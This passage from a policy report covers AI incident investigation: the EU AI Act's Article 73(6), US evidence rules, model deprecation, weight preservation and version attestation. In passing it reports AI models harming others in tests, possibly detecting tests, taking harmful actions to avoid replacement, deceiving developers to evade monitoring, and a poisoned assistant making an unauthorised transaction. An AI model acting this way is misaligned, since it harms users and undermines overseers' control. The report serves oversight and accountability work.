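A replay on a newer model is therefore more informative when the model misbehaves. If the new version attacks, the developer hasn't fixed the problem, at least not for cases in which the model treats the scenario as unreal. If the new version behaves well, it may be safer, it may have detected the test, or there may have been too few runs to catch a rare failure.

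Investigators could learn little about the original incident even from a perfect result. If AISI's researchers had been able to test only Opus 5.5, which never attacked, they would have had no attack to explain.

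## What the law says about altering a system after an incident

AISI could replay its incident because Mythos 5 was still available. When a company has replaced the version involved in an incident, the investigator needs to know whether any law required the company to keep it. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules with physical objects or documents in mind. The rule closest to this subject is a sentence in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence.

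### Article 73(6) of the AI Act

Article 73 covers serious incidents involving AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

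The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report the incident to a national regulator within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 73* bars it from performing "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the competent authorities that it plans to do so.

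Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. On Monday a customer reports that the software has been rejecting applicants of one ethnic group. The engineers suspect that the latest ranking model is the cause, and they can replace it by Wednesday. Whether they may do so, and what they have to do first, depends on how one reads that sentence.

### Does it cover urgent repairs?

On a narrow reading, the restriction on altering a system doesn't apply to engineers who replace a faulty model, because it covers only a type of investigation and they are making a repair. Article 20 of the Act also requires providers to correct a system immediately if they have reason to think it doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

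The sentence's origin supports this reading. Lawmakers took it almost word for word from Article 89 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which restricts investigations that alter "the device or a sample of the batch concerned". This makes sense for physical objects, because engineers may have to cut open a pacemaker to find out why it failed, and after that nobody else can examine it intact. Article 87 of the same regulation separately requires manufacturers to report repairs to devices still in use before carrying them out, unless the repair is too urgent to wait. The AI Act has no matching rule with that exception, so one could infer that lawmakers meant to restrict destructive tests and leave repairs alone.

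The wording just before the sentence supports the opposite reading, because it says the provider's investigations "shall include a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action". If corrective action is part of the investigation, replacing the ranking model is an investigation that alters the system. This argument depends on the comma. The Medical Device Regulation has no comma at that point, and reads more naturally as requiring an assessment of both the incident and the corrective action. A comma is weak support for a legal duty, especially in a law with equally authentic versions in 24 languages.

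A better argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one would give the rule little practical effect. Repairing an AI system usually puts the evidence at more risk than investigating it does, because engineers can copy the software and test the copy without altering the original. EU courts tend to prefer interpretations that give a rule some practical effect.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) leans towards the broad reading, treating any change that could harm the assessment as an alteration that the provider must report. Its examples include software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the components directly involved, as well as overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying logs. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, tells clients that they must not alter the system in a way that could affect the evaluation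 until they have informed the authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* also lists updating or reconfiguring the affected components among the changes the draft flags.

However, the draft discusses all this under the heading "Obligation to investigate" and doesn't mention urgent repairs. It is also unfinished, and its list of factors ends with an ellipsis in square brackets. I think the broad reading is better, because it protects the evidence that the rule seems meant to protect. Even final guidance wouldn't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over what the rule means.

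The Commission was supposed to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. It published the draft that September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that the Commission had not published the final version, and it still doesn't appear to have done so. National guidance adds little. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), reproduces the sentence in its guide to incident reporting, but its explanation of the provider's duties covers exemptions, deadlines and who has to report.

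### Is informing the authorities enough?

Even on the broad reading, the company could replace its model on Monday afternoon. It has to inform the authority, but it doesn't need permission or have to wait for a reply. It can send an incomplete report first and the full one later. An email takes minutes to write, so the rule hardly delays an urgent repair.

The exception would be an emergency in which an engineer fixes a dangerous fault before anyone has notified a regulator. The Medical Device Regulation allows for this kind of emergency, but the AI Act doesn't. The Commission could say in the final guidance that a provider may notify the regulator immediately after the fix if it has kept a copy of the old version.

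Notice alone is weak protection for an investigator. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, but the company could lawfully replace the model an hour after giving notice. The authority would at least know that the system had changed and when, which is more than NHTSA knew about some of Tesla's updates. But Article 73 doesn't specify what the notice must contain or require the company to keep the old model.

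Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act as amended in July 2026, shows the authority's other powers. National authorities can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. The article that grants these powers doesn't mention model weights or expressly let an authority order a company to preserve anything.

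The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has a stronger power. It oversees many of the systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can order these companies to provide access to their systems and to "retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" for assessing compliance. Weights are arguably data, so the AI Office could try to use this power to preserve an old model. But it would have to issue the order before the company deleted the model, and the company might dispute whether the order covered weights.

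### What if the provider doesn't know?

Suppose instead that the company replaces the model in a scheduled update on Wednesday and the complaint arrives on Friday. The company seems to have done nothing wrong. Its duty arises "following the reporting of a serious incident" and concerns how it investigates, and on Wednesday it knew of no incident to report or investigate. The draft guidance counts software updates as alterations, but the duty begins only once the provider knows of the incident.

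Punishing a company for an ordinary update made in good faith would be hard to justify. But the investigator still loses the version involved in the incident, just as she would if the company had replaced it in bad faith, and ordinary updates may often cause this loss when a service changes every week. A rule to prevent it would have to require companies to keep old versions routinely, before anyone knew which ones would matter.

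The restriction is harder to apply when a company knows of a possible incident but hasn't yet reported it. Read literally, the restriction begins after the report, so a company could learn of an incident, alter the system for two weeks and then report on the fifteenth day. This would reward late reporting. Taylor Wessing's version of the rule would prevent it by requiring the system to stay as it is until the authorities know. A staged rollout raises a similar problem. If half the customers already have the new ranking model when the complaint arrives, each further installation removes another running copy of the old one. Under the draft guidance, the company should probably inform the authority before continuing.

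The rule also applies only to the provider of the high-risk system. If the hiring software runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company could replace the model on Wednesday without knowing about the complaint, and neither company would have broken Article 73(6). A national authority can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the underlying model. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, and the model may change again in that time.

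### Which systems, and from when

| System | Does Article 73(6) cover it? | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, if the provider has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law | Only for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
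| AI in medical devices | Only for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars and aircraft | No | None |
| Chatbots with no high-risk use | No | None |

Formally, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendment left that date and paragraph 6 unchanged but postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the duty in Article 73 doesn't seem to cover any systems.

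Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) Repairing an old system could therefore bring it under the Act, if the repair changed the design enough.

Even if all the dates had passed, the article would not have covered the Waymo and Tesla cases, because the EU regulates cars under separate laws. It would probably not have covered ChatGPT's flattery or Grok's posts about Hitler either, since general conversation is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

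### Logs and records under the Act

Other articles of the AI Act require records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation must identify the system's version, explain how it relates to earlier versions and describe relevant changes over the system's life.

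Because these periods differ, an investigator who arrived eight months after an incident could have a full written history of the versions but no logs from the day of the incident. None of these articles expressly requires a provider to keep an old version in a form that can still run. The articles begin to apply on the same delayed dates as the other high-risk rules.

### General-purpose models and the US frontier laws

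Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 doesn't require them to inform the AI Office before they change a model.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models gives more detail. A signatory must tell the AI Office which model was involved, what led to the harm, what it has done in response and, once it has one, its analysis of the root cause. It must keep the relevant information for at least five years. An investigator would therefore have a good chance of learning that the model had been repaired, but might not find the unrepaired version, because the code's incident commitment covers documentation rather than weights.

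Developers have begun to report incidents to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face to the office. They argue that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not cover future ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

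California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition includes some events that have hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description.

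New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of an incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one. Neither state expressly requires a developer to keep the version of the system involved or to delay changing it while officials examine it.

### Wreckage, version numbers and hidden defects

Aviation has a much stricter rule. Under US federal regulations, the operator of a crashed aircraft must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and the maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Before then, nobody may disturb the wreckage except to rescue people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. Anyone who has to move it must first, if possible, record its original position and condition in sketches, notes and photographs.

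This rule comes close to a policy of copying a system before repairing it. Helping injured people takes priority over preserving evidence, but anyone who disturbs the evidence should record it first. The rule applies only to the aircraft in the accident, so an airline can repair the rest of its fleet immediately. Software makers often send the same update to every vehicle, including the one that crashed. They could instead exclude that vehicle from the rollout and save whatever was running on their own servers at the time of the crash.

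UN Regulation No. 156 deals directly with vehicle software. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States doesn't use it. A manufacturer must:

- give the software that affects a vehicle's legal approval an identification number
- record the relevant software versions before and after each update, with data for checking that the software is intact
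- identify which vehicles an update is meant for
- assess whether the update affects an approved system, and if necessary go back to the approval authority

An investigator could use these records to establish which approved software a crashed car should have had, and to check whether a copy from the manufacturer matched it. This would have answered the question NHTSA and Austin's school district kept asking about individual cars. But the regulation requires a record of each version, not a working copy, and it doesn't stop a manufacturer from updating a car after a crash.

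Chinese regulators have focused on carmakers that use updates to avoid a recall. Since November 2020, a company that removes a safety defect with an over-the-air update has had to file a recall plan with the State Administration for Market Regulation. If the update fails, the company must recall the cars again. In 2025 the regulator and China's industry ministry tightened the filing rules for updates and warned carmakers not to use them to conceal defects or escape responsibility. US recall law imposes a similar duty to file, as NHTSA reminded Tesla in 2021. The Chinese rules make it harder to hide that a defect existed, but they are not designed to let an outsider run the defective software.

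### Lost evidence in American courts

In American courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins once a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. The duty doesn't depend on what kind of product caused the harm.

A repair can breach the duty to preserve evidence. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a driver claimed that his airbag had failed to deploy in a crash. His experts examined the car soon afterward, but GM did not learn of the claim for almost three years, and by then the car had been repaired. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case because GM could no longer examine the main evidence. Manufacturers have the same duty. A company whose software has just injured someone can usually foresee a claim, so it should preserve that version of the software even if it installs a new one everywhere else the same day.

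For electronic data, federal judges follow Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. They ask a series of questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the data because it expected or was involved in a lawsuit?
2. Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the data from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case?

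If the answer to all four questions is yes, the judge can order measures to cure the harm, but no more than necessary. The judge can impose the most severe sanctions only if he or she finds that the party that lost the data intended to deprive the other side of it. Those sanctions are to presume that the data was unfavourable to that party, to tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or to decide the case against that party.

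A company that overwrites the only copy of a model while hurrying to protect its users probably has no such intent. The rule is therefore fairly lenient toward hasty repairs, and an injured person may find it very hard to prove that a deletion was deliberate. In *Benavides*, the judge found negligence but no deliberate destruction, so the rule would have barred the most severe sanctions even if the plaintiffs had never recovered the data.

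People have brought several of the chatbot lawsuits in California's state courts, which have their own rules. California law generally protects a party from sanctions if the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system overwrote data, but this doesn't remove the duty to preserve the data. A weekly model update might count as routine operation before a company hears of an injury, but that would be much harder to argue afterwards.

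### Rule 407 and the fear of admitting fault

A company might also hesitate to repair a system because a jury could treat the repair as an admission of fault. If a company later takes a measure that would have made an injury less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the injured person from using that measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The lawmakers mainly wanted to avoid discouraging people from making things safer. A repair is also weak evidence of fault, since a careful company may improve a product that was already reasonably safe.

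The protection has limits. A court can admit evidence of the repair for another purpose, for instance if the company disputes that a safer design was feasible. The rule also doesn't cover measures taken before the plaintiff's injury. If the van company in the first section wrote its correction on Tuesday, and a van without it hit a second cyclist on Thursday, the second cyclist could try to use the correction as evidence. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the point have held that the rule protects the repair but not the company's investigation of what went wrong.

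California gives less protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that California's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, in which an injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous merely to avoid having a repair used as evidence against it, because doing so would expose it to many more claims. The argument seems at least as strong for a company that serves one model to hundreds of millions of people.

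Rule 407 gives no reason to destroy the old version. It limits how a jury may use the repair, but the injured person can still ask for the old software, the new software and the records of the change before trial. A company can therefore repair the system at once, with some protection against the repair being treated as an admission of fault, but it must still preserve what it replaced. Incident reporting in Europe has a similar safeguard. According to act legal, the Commission's template for general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

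### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for defective products, treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products placed on the market after that date. Unlike Article 73 of the AI Act, it isn't limited to high-risk systems, and it covers cars.

An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This may be a stronger incentive than American sanctions, because the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company meant to hide anything.

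The words "at its disposal" leave a gap, because a company that has deleted the old version could argue that it has nothing to disclose and so has not failed to disclose it. How far that argument succeeds will depend on national courts, some of which may treat the deletion itself as a failure to disclose. A court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. If the model no longer exists, the injured person has a good argument that proof is excessively difficult, but still needs enough evidence to show that a defect is likely.

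The directive also partly protects repairs, because a court can't find a product defective solely because the manufacturer later released a better version or an update. But a manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It therefore has good reason to repair the product and to keep the old version, which may be its best evidence that the product was safe.

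### What courts and regulators have ordered AI companies to keep

The best-known preservation order against an AI company covers records of users' conversations. In May 2025, in a copyright case over the use of The New York Times' articles to train models, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). OpenAI asked the court to reconsider. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, accepting the inference that some users might want to delete data because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. The continuing duty to preserve logs ended that October.

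This order covered the model's answers but not the model itself. It also made OpenAI keep conversations that users had expected it to delete, a problem that an order to preserve weights would mostly avoid. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing its tools for searching them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

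A court order to preserve a model would most naturally arise in a lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a former partner who stalked her. According to her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), an emergency request to the court, the man encoded a death threat through ChatGPT and sent it to her family. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept his account blocked. The block may protect her, but it doesn't preserve GPT-4o, the model she blames, which OpenAI has retired from ChatGPT.

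No publicly available court order in a chatbot-harm case appears to have required a company to keep a particular model version usable. Even without an order, companies have a duty to preserve evidence relevant to a lawsuit, which can include model versions. A family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of a teenager who had used GPT-4o, so OpenAI has had reason to preserve the versions in dispute since then, at the latest. Parties usually ask for an order only when they suspect that the other side isn't preserving evidence, and an injured user may not know that "GPT-4o" was the name of several versions.

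In January 2025 the European Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about future changes to the algorithms that recommend posts, so that it could examine those changes later. In January 2026, after the reports about Grok's sexualised images, the Commission extended the order to require X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026. It issued both orders under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office's new retention power is worded similarly.

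The 2026 order could have covered Grok's system prompts, filter settings and change logs, which would help establish which version produced the images. "Data relating to Grok" might even include the weights. But the Commission's public description of the order doesn't mention weights or a runnable copy of the model, and under a narrow reading X could have complied by storing documents while it replaced the model.

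## Archived models, investigator access and proof of which version ran

AI companies usually retire a hosted model within a few years, whether or not it has caused harm, because it takes up chips that a newer model could use. They announce the retirement in advance and call this announcement deprecation. After the retirement date, an investigator can rarely test the model without the company's help.

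### How much notice customers get

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's deprecation policy and Google's *Gemini deprecations* give the terms for customers who call models directly.

| Developer | Notice before retirement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but as little as two weeks for previews | Standard access ends, though some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
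| Google | Gemini 2.0 models had an earliest shutdown date about a year after release | Google turns the model off |

These periods are short compared with an investigation. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January, 60 days later, whereas Koopman expects the NTSB's report on Waymo and school buses to take 12 to 24 months. However, Anthropic doesn't plan to retire Mythos 5, the model in AISI's incident, before June 2027.

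OpenAI can give less notice before retiring a model if safety or compliance requires it. This is sensible, but it means a model that has hurt people may become unavailable sooner than one that hasn't.

Investigators also need to know what happens to requests for the old model. At Anthropic these requests fail, which shows that the model is gone. Google announced on 1 December 2026 that it would automatically route requests for some of its models to replacements, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. An investigator who missed the announcement could test a replacement by mistake. The same could have happened when Together AI redirected requests for its Mistral model.

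ChatGPT users can also mistake a newer model for the one involved in an incident. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, conversations with retired models continue on newer ones. If a parent opens a dead child's conversation with a retired model and types another question, a different model will answer.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred its warmth. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

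Developers lost access in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 17 February 2026 as the end date for chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version used in ChatGPT. Two versions dated August and November 2024 remain available until 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that date, although its policy is to give six for generally available models. A user of the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained about the lack of "required notice".

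A group of people were already suing OpenAI over GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. California's courts have combined the early stages of their cases (twelve, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. A central issue is whether GPT-4o was a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*.

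The project, which brought more than half of the cases, welcomed the retirement as a victory for the families. In *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), it also argued that the timing was no coincidence, because OpenAI announced the retirement a day before a judge allowed the suits to be joined. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because OpenAI had told developers in November that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest in February, so it had planned at least part of the retirement before the judge's decision. The lawsuits may still have influenced the plan, since a family had already sued over GPT-4o in August 2025.

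The plaintiffs could try to use the model's retirement as evidence of a defect, because California law does little to keep evidence of later repairs out of strict liability cases. OpenAI could reply that it retired other models on the same day and that few people still used this one.

The retirement also makes the plaintiffs more dependent on OpenAI for evidence. Their experts can test the two 2024 versions until January, but OpenAI later changed the version that ChatGPT used, including in the flattering update of April 2025. The versions still available may therefore not be the ones used by someone harmed in spring 2025. The woman who says GPT-4o helped a former partner to stalk her sued on 9 April 2026, six days after the last business customers lost the model. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that he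 used it to produce many false clinical-style reports about her. To find out how readily the model wrote such reports, her experts would need OpenAI to run the version he used.

OpenAI probably has to keep the disputed versions because of the lawsuits, but its deprecation policy doesn't mention weights. Lify, an independent developer, asked in the OpenAI forum post *Developer api/concern gpt-4* whether the company stores or deletes the weights of retired models. Lify also proposed that OpenAI document a major model's behaviour and known limitations before retiring it, and give researchers and civil society time to comment.

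### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models "deployed for significant internal use". In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on 4 November, Anthropic gives four drawbacks of retiring models:

- In fictional tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse.
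- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers lose the chance to study old models and compare them with new ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Incident investigation is not on the list, and the promise covers only part of what an investigator needs. The weights alone would not have helped an investigator explain Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025, which were in the surrounding code and hardware settings. Anthropic doesn't define "significant internal use", so it is unclear whether the promise covers every experimental model. One of the attacks Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved an internal research model.

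Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts. These interviews can't replace a replay, because a model's answers may not match its behaviour, as AISI found with Mythos 5.

The company has since gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its app and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it says it intends to grant these requests liberally but makes no similar commitment for other models. Later in January, it repeated its promise about weights in the constitution that sets out Claude's intended character, as The Decoder reported. It hopes to reopen past models to the public at some point. Until then, outsiders have no right to use most of the weights it has stored, and they can't check that it still has them.

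### The cost of a copy and the cost of running it

Storing a model's weights is cheap. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, one copy costs $480 a year. A company that kept three copies of each of 100 versions would pay $144,000 a year, which is very little for a company that trains models of this size.

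Running the model costs far more than storing it because the weights have to fit in the memory of specialised chips. The weights alone would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Suppose the company uses 32 chips, to leave room for users' conversations, and each costs $2 an hour. Keeping the model running would then cost about $560,000 a year, more than a thousand times the cost of storing one copy.

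Anthropic writes that the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in line with their number. This is a good reason to retire models, but it doesn't apply to an investigator who needs one model for a short time. At the same prices, she could use those 32 chips for a week for under $11,000.

Rebuilding everything around the weights is the harder problem. An investigator may need an old compiler, a type of chip that the company no longer uses, and the exact rounding the host applied to the weights. The way customers send requests can also change. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the latest version of its programming interface, and requests that include it now return an error. To replay an older request with its original settings, the investigator would need an earlier version of the interface as well as the old model.

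A company can reduce this work by storing the complete software environment with each version and occasionally checking that it still runs. A few prompts with saved answers would make a useful test. If the restored model gave very different answers, engineers could look for the missing part while the people who built the system still remembered it.

### Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's proposal

Ezell and colleagues divide the information investigators need into what belongs in every incident report and more sensitive material that companies should keep in case someone asks for it. A report should give the exact versions of the model and the surrounding system, and harmless technical details such as the temperature and the random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices). It should link to any public documentation and list the tools the agent used and their versions. It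 can also include the activity log, with private information removed.

The material to keep is much more extensive:

- **Activity logs.** The company should record what went into and came out of each component, not just the model. If a filter missed a malicious email, investigators could then see what the filter had received.
- **Change logs.** For each new version, the company should record the data, feedback and training methods it used, and any changes to the surrounding code.
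- **Tool records.** These should show how the agent gained access to each tool, what it did there, what errors it met and how the tool's state changed. For a shopping agent, this would include the contents of the basket before and after.

For serious incidents, the researchers also want companies to give investigators secure access to the version involved, in its original runtime environment. Investigators could work at the company's offices or use a connection that shows more of the model's internal workings than customers can see. They cite British and American government institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 model before its release as an example of such cooperation.

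Outsiders with a change log and access to the April version of GPT-4o could have checked much of OpenAI's account of the update that made the model flatter users, though they could not have confirmed which change caused the flattery.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that, without regulation, companies would have to adopt most of this voluntarily. Organisations also have no secure system for sharing such records, and regulators with the right to see them may lack the expertise to analyse them. If only a few people can see the evidence, the public can do little to check their conclusions. The researchers suggest publishing part of the data, or regular reports on trends.

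### What each investigator can preserve

The benefit of any archive depends on who can use it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

| Investigator | What it can preserve | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider, with full access | Weights, training data and the records of how it built the model | Poisoned training examples probably caused the steering (high confidence) |
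| The financial firm, with partial access | Logs, prompts, settings, tool records and its document store | A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself (medium confidence) |
| The regulator, with outside access only | Conversations, times and the version name | The assistant behaved harmfully, but the cause could be the model or its inputs (low confidence) |

By the time the regulator starts work, the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise outside investigators to ask the provider for evidence early and to describe in their report what they could not obtain. They present the framework as a starting point that nobody has yet tested on a large set of real investigations.

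High confidence also depends on trusting the provider. A provider that examines its own model has the best evidence, but it may prefer to blame poisoned data from a supplier rather than its own training methods. A regulator with copies of the same material could check the provider's explanation.

The researchers' ranking of evidence by how quickly it disappears has nine levels in full. It adapts a rule that investigators of ordinary computers follow:

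| Evidence | What can save it |
|---|---|
| 1. The chips' working memory | Special recording tools installed before the incident |
| 2. The full text the model received | Logging at the server |
| 3. Requests and tool commands in transit | A network recording that is already running |
| 4. The serving program's memory | A memory copy, though current tools interpret it poorly |
| 5. Server logs | Logging that someone has switched on |
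| 6. The document store | A dated copy |
| 7. The agent's saved memory and record of actions | Software that keeps them |
| 8. Weights and saved stages of training | A copy held by the provider |
| 9. Training data and the model's history | The original developer's records |

Investigators should first collect the evidence they can reach that will disappear soonest. Much of the evidence in the first four rows will be gone before a user complains, so the ranking is at least as useful for deciding what to record in advance. Saving full records only after an automatic alarm won't solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents, and a company relying on alarms would have lost some of the evidence in those cases.

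Weights normally last for years, but if a company is about to overwrite its only copy in an urgent repair, they may disappear before the logs do. An investigator who hears that a hotfix is coming should ask for a copy of the current version first, even though weights rank near the bottom of the table.

### How version attestation could work

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a version attestation to prove that the old model a provider hands over is the one from the day of the incident. They describe this as a missing capability and don't specify a mechanism, but engineers could build much of it from three standard tools.

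A hash is a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single weight would change the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved some data. A timestamp is a signed statement from an independent service that it received a hash at a particular time.

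The provider could combine them like this:

1. Before a release, it computes a hash for each part of the system, such as the weights, system prompt, filters and serving code. It puts these hashes in a list and signs the list.
2. It sends a hash of the signed list to a timestamping service. This doesn't reveal the weights. For a short text such as a system prompt, the provider should add a secret random number before hashing, or someone could guess the wording and check the guess.
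3. Whenever the model answers, the server creates a signed receipt. The receipt contains hashes of the full input, any retrieved documents and the answer, along with the time and the hash of the list from step 1. The user gets a copy.
4. After an incident, the user gives the investigator the conversation and the receipt. The provider gives her the archived files and the full input, including any hidden instructions.
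5. She computes the hashes again. If they match, she has the files that the receipt refers to, and she can start replaying the incident.

A busy service can't send every receipt to a timestamping service separately. It can instead hash the receipts in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains, then have that hash timestamped. A billion receipts take 30 rounds. To prove later that one receipt belonged to the batch, the provider needs only 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, less than a kilobyte in total.

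This would solve the van company's problem from the first section. If the company had sent the hash of Monday's software to a timestamping service that day, it couldn't later pass off a more flattering version as the original. A provider that has to notify a regulator under Article 73(6) of the AI Act before altering a system could include the old version's hash in the notification.

A dishonest provider could still cheat. Its server could run one model and sign a receipt naming another, because the signature proves only what the provider claimed. The provider could also leave a component off the list. If xAI had attested Grok's weights and public prompt in July 2025 but not the code that ran before the model, every hash could have matched while the faulty code stayed hidden. Or the provider could delete the old files. The receipt would still prove that a particular version had existed, which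 might help in court, but nobody could replay the incident, because a model can't be reconstructed from its hash.

Secure hardware makes the first kind of cheating harder. Some processors can measure the software they load and sign the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. An investigator who relies on that signature has to trust the manufacturer, and the measurement covers only the parts of the system that run on that hardware. She can also use the statistical tests that detect unannounced changes to compare the archived model's answers with many saved answers from the time of the incident. This should reveal whether the provider substituted a very different model, but she might miss a small change.

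Attestation can also fail when the operator is honest. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge receipts, and signature methods may weaken over the decades an archive might last. For example, Anthropic reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Archivists would therefore need to renew signatures and timestamps with stronger methods before the old ones failed.

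Even a perfect attestation wouldn't make the model repeat its answer. But if a replay produced a harmless answer, the attestation would show that the right version had produced it, so the investigator would know to run that version more times instead of looking for another.

### Escrow and public archives

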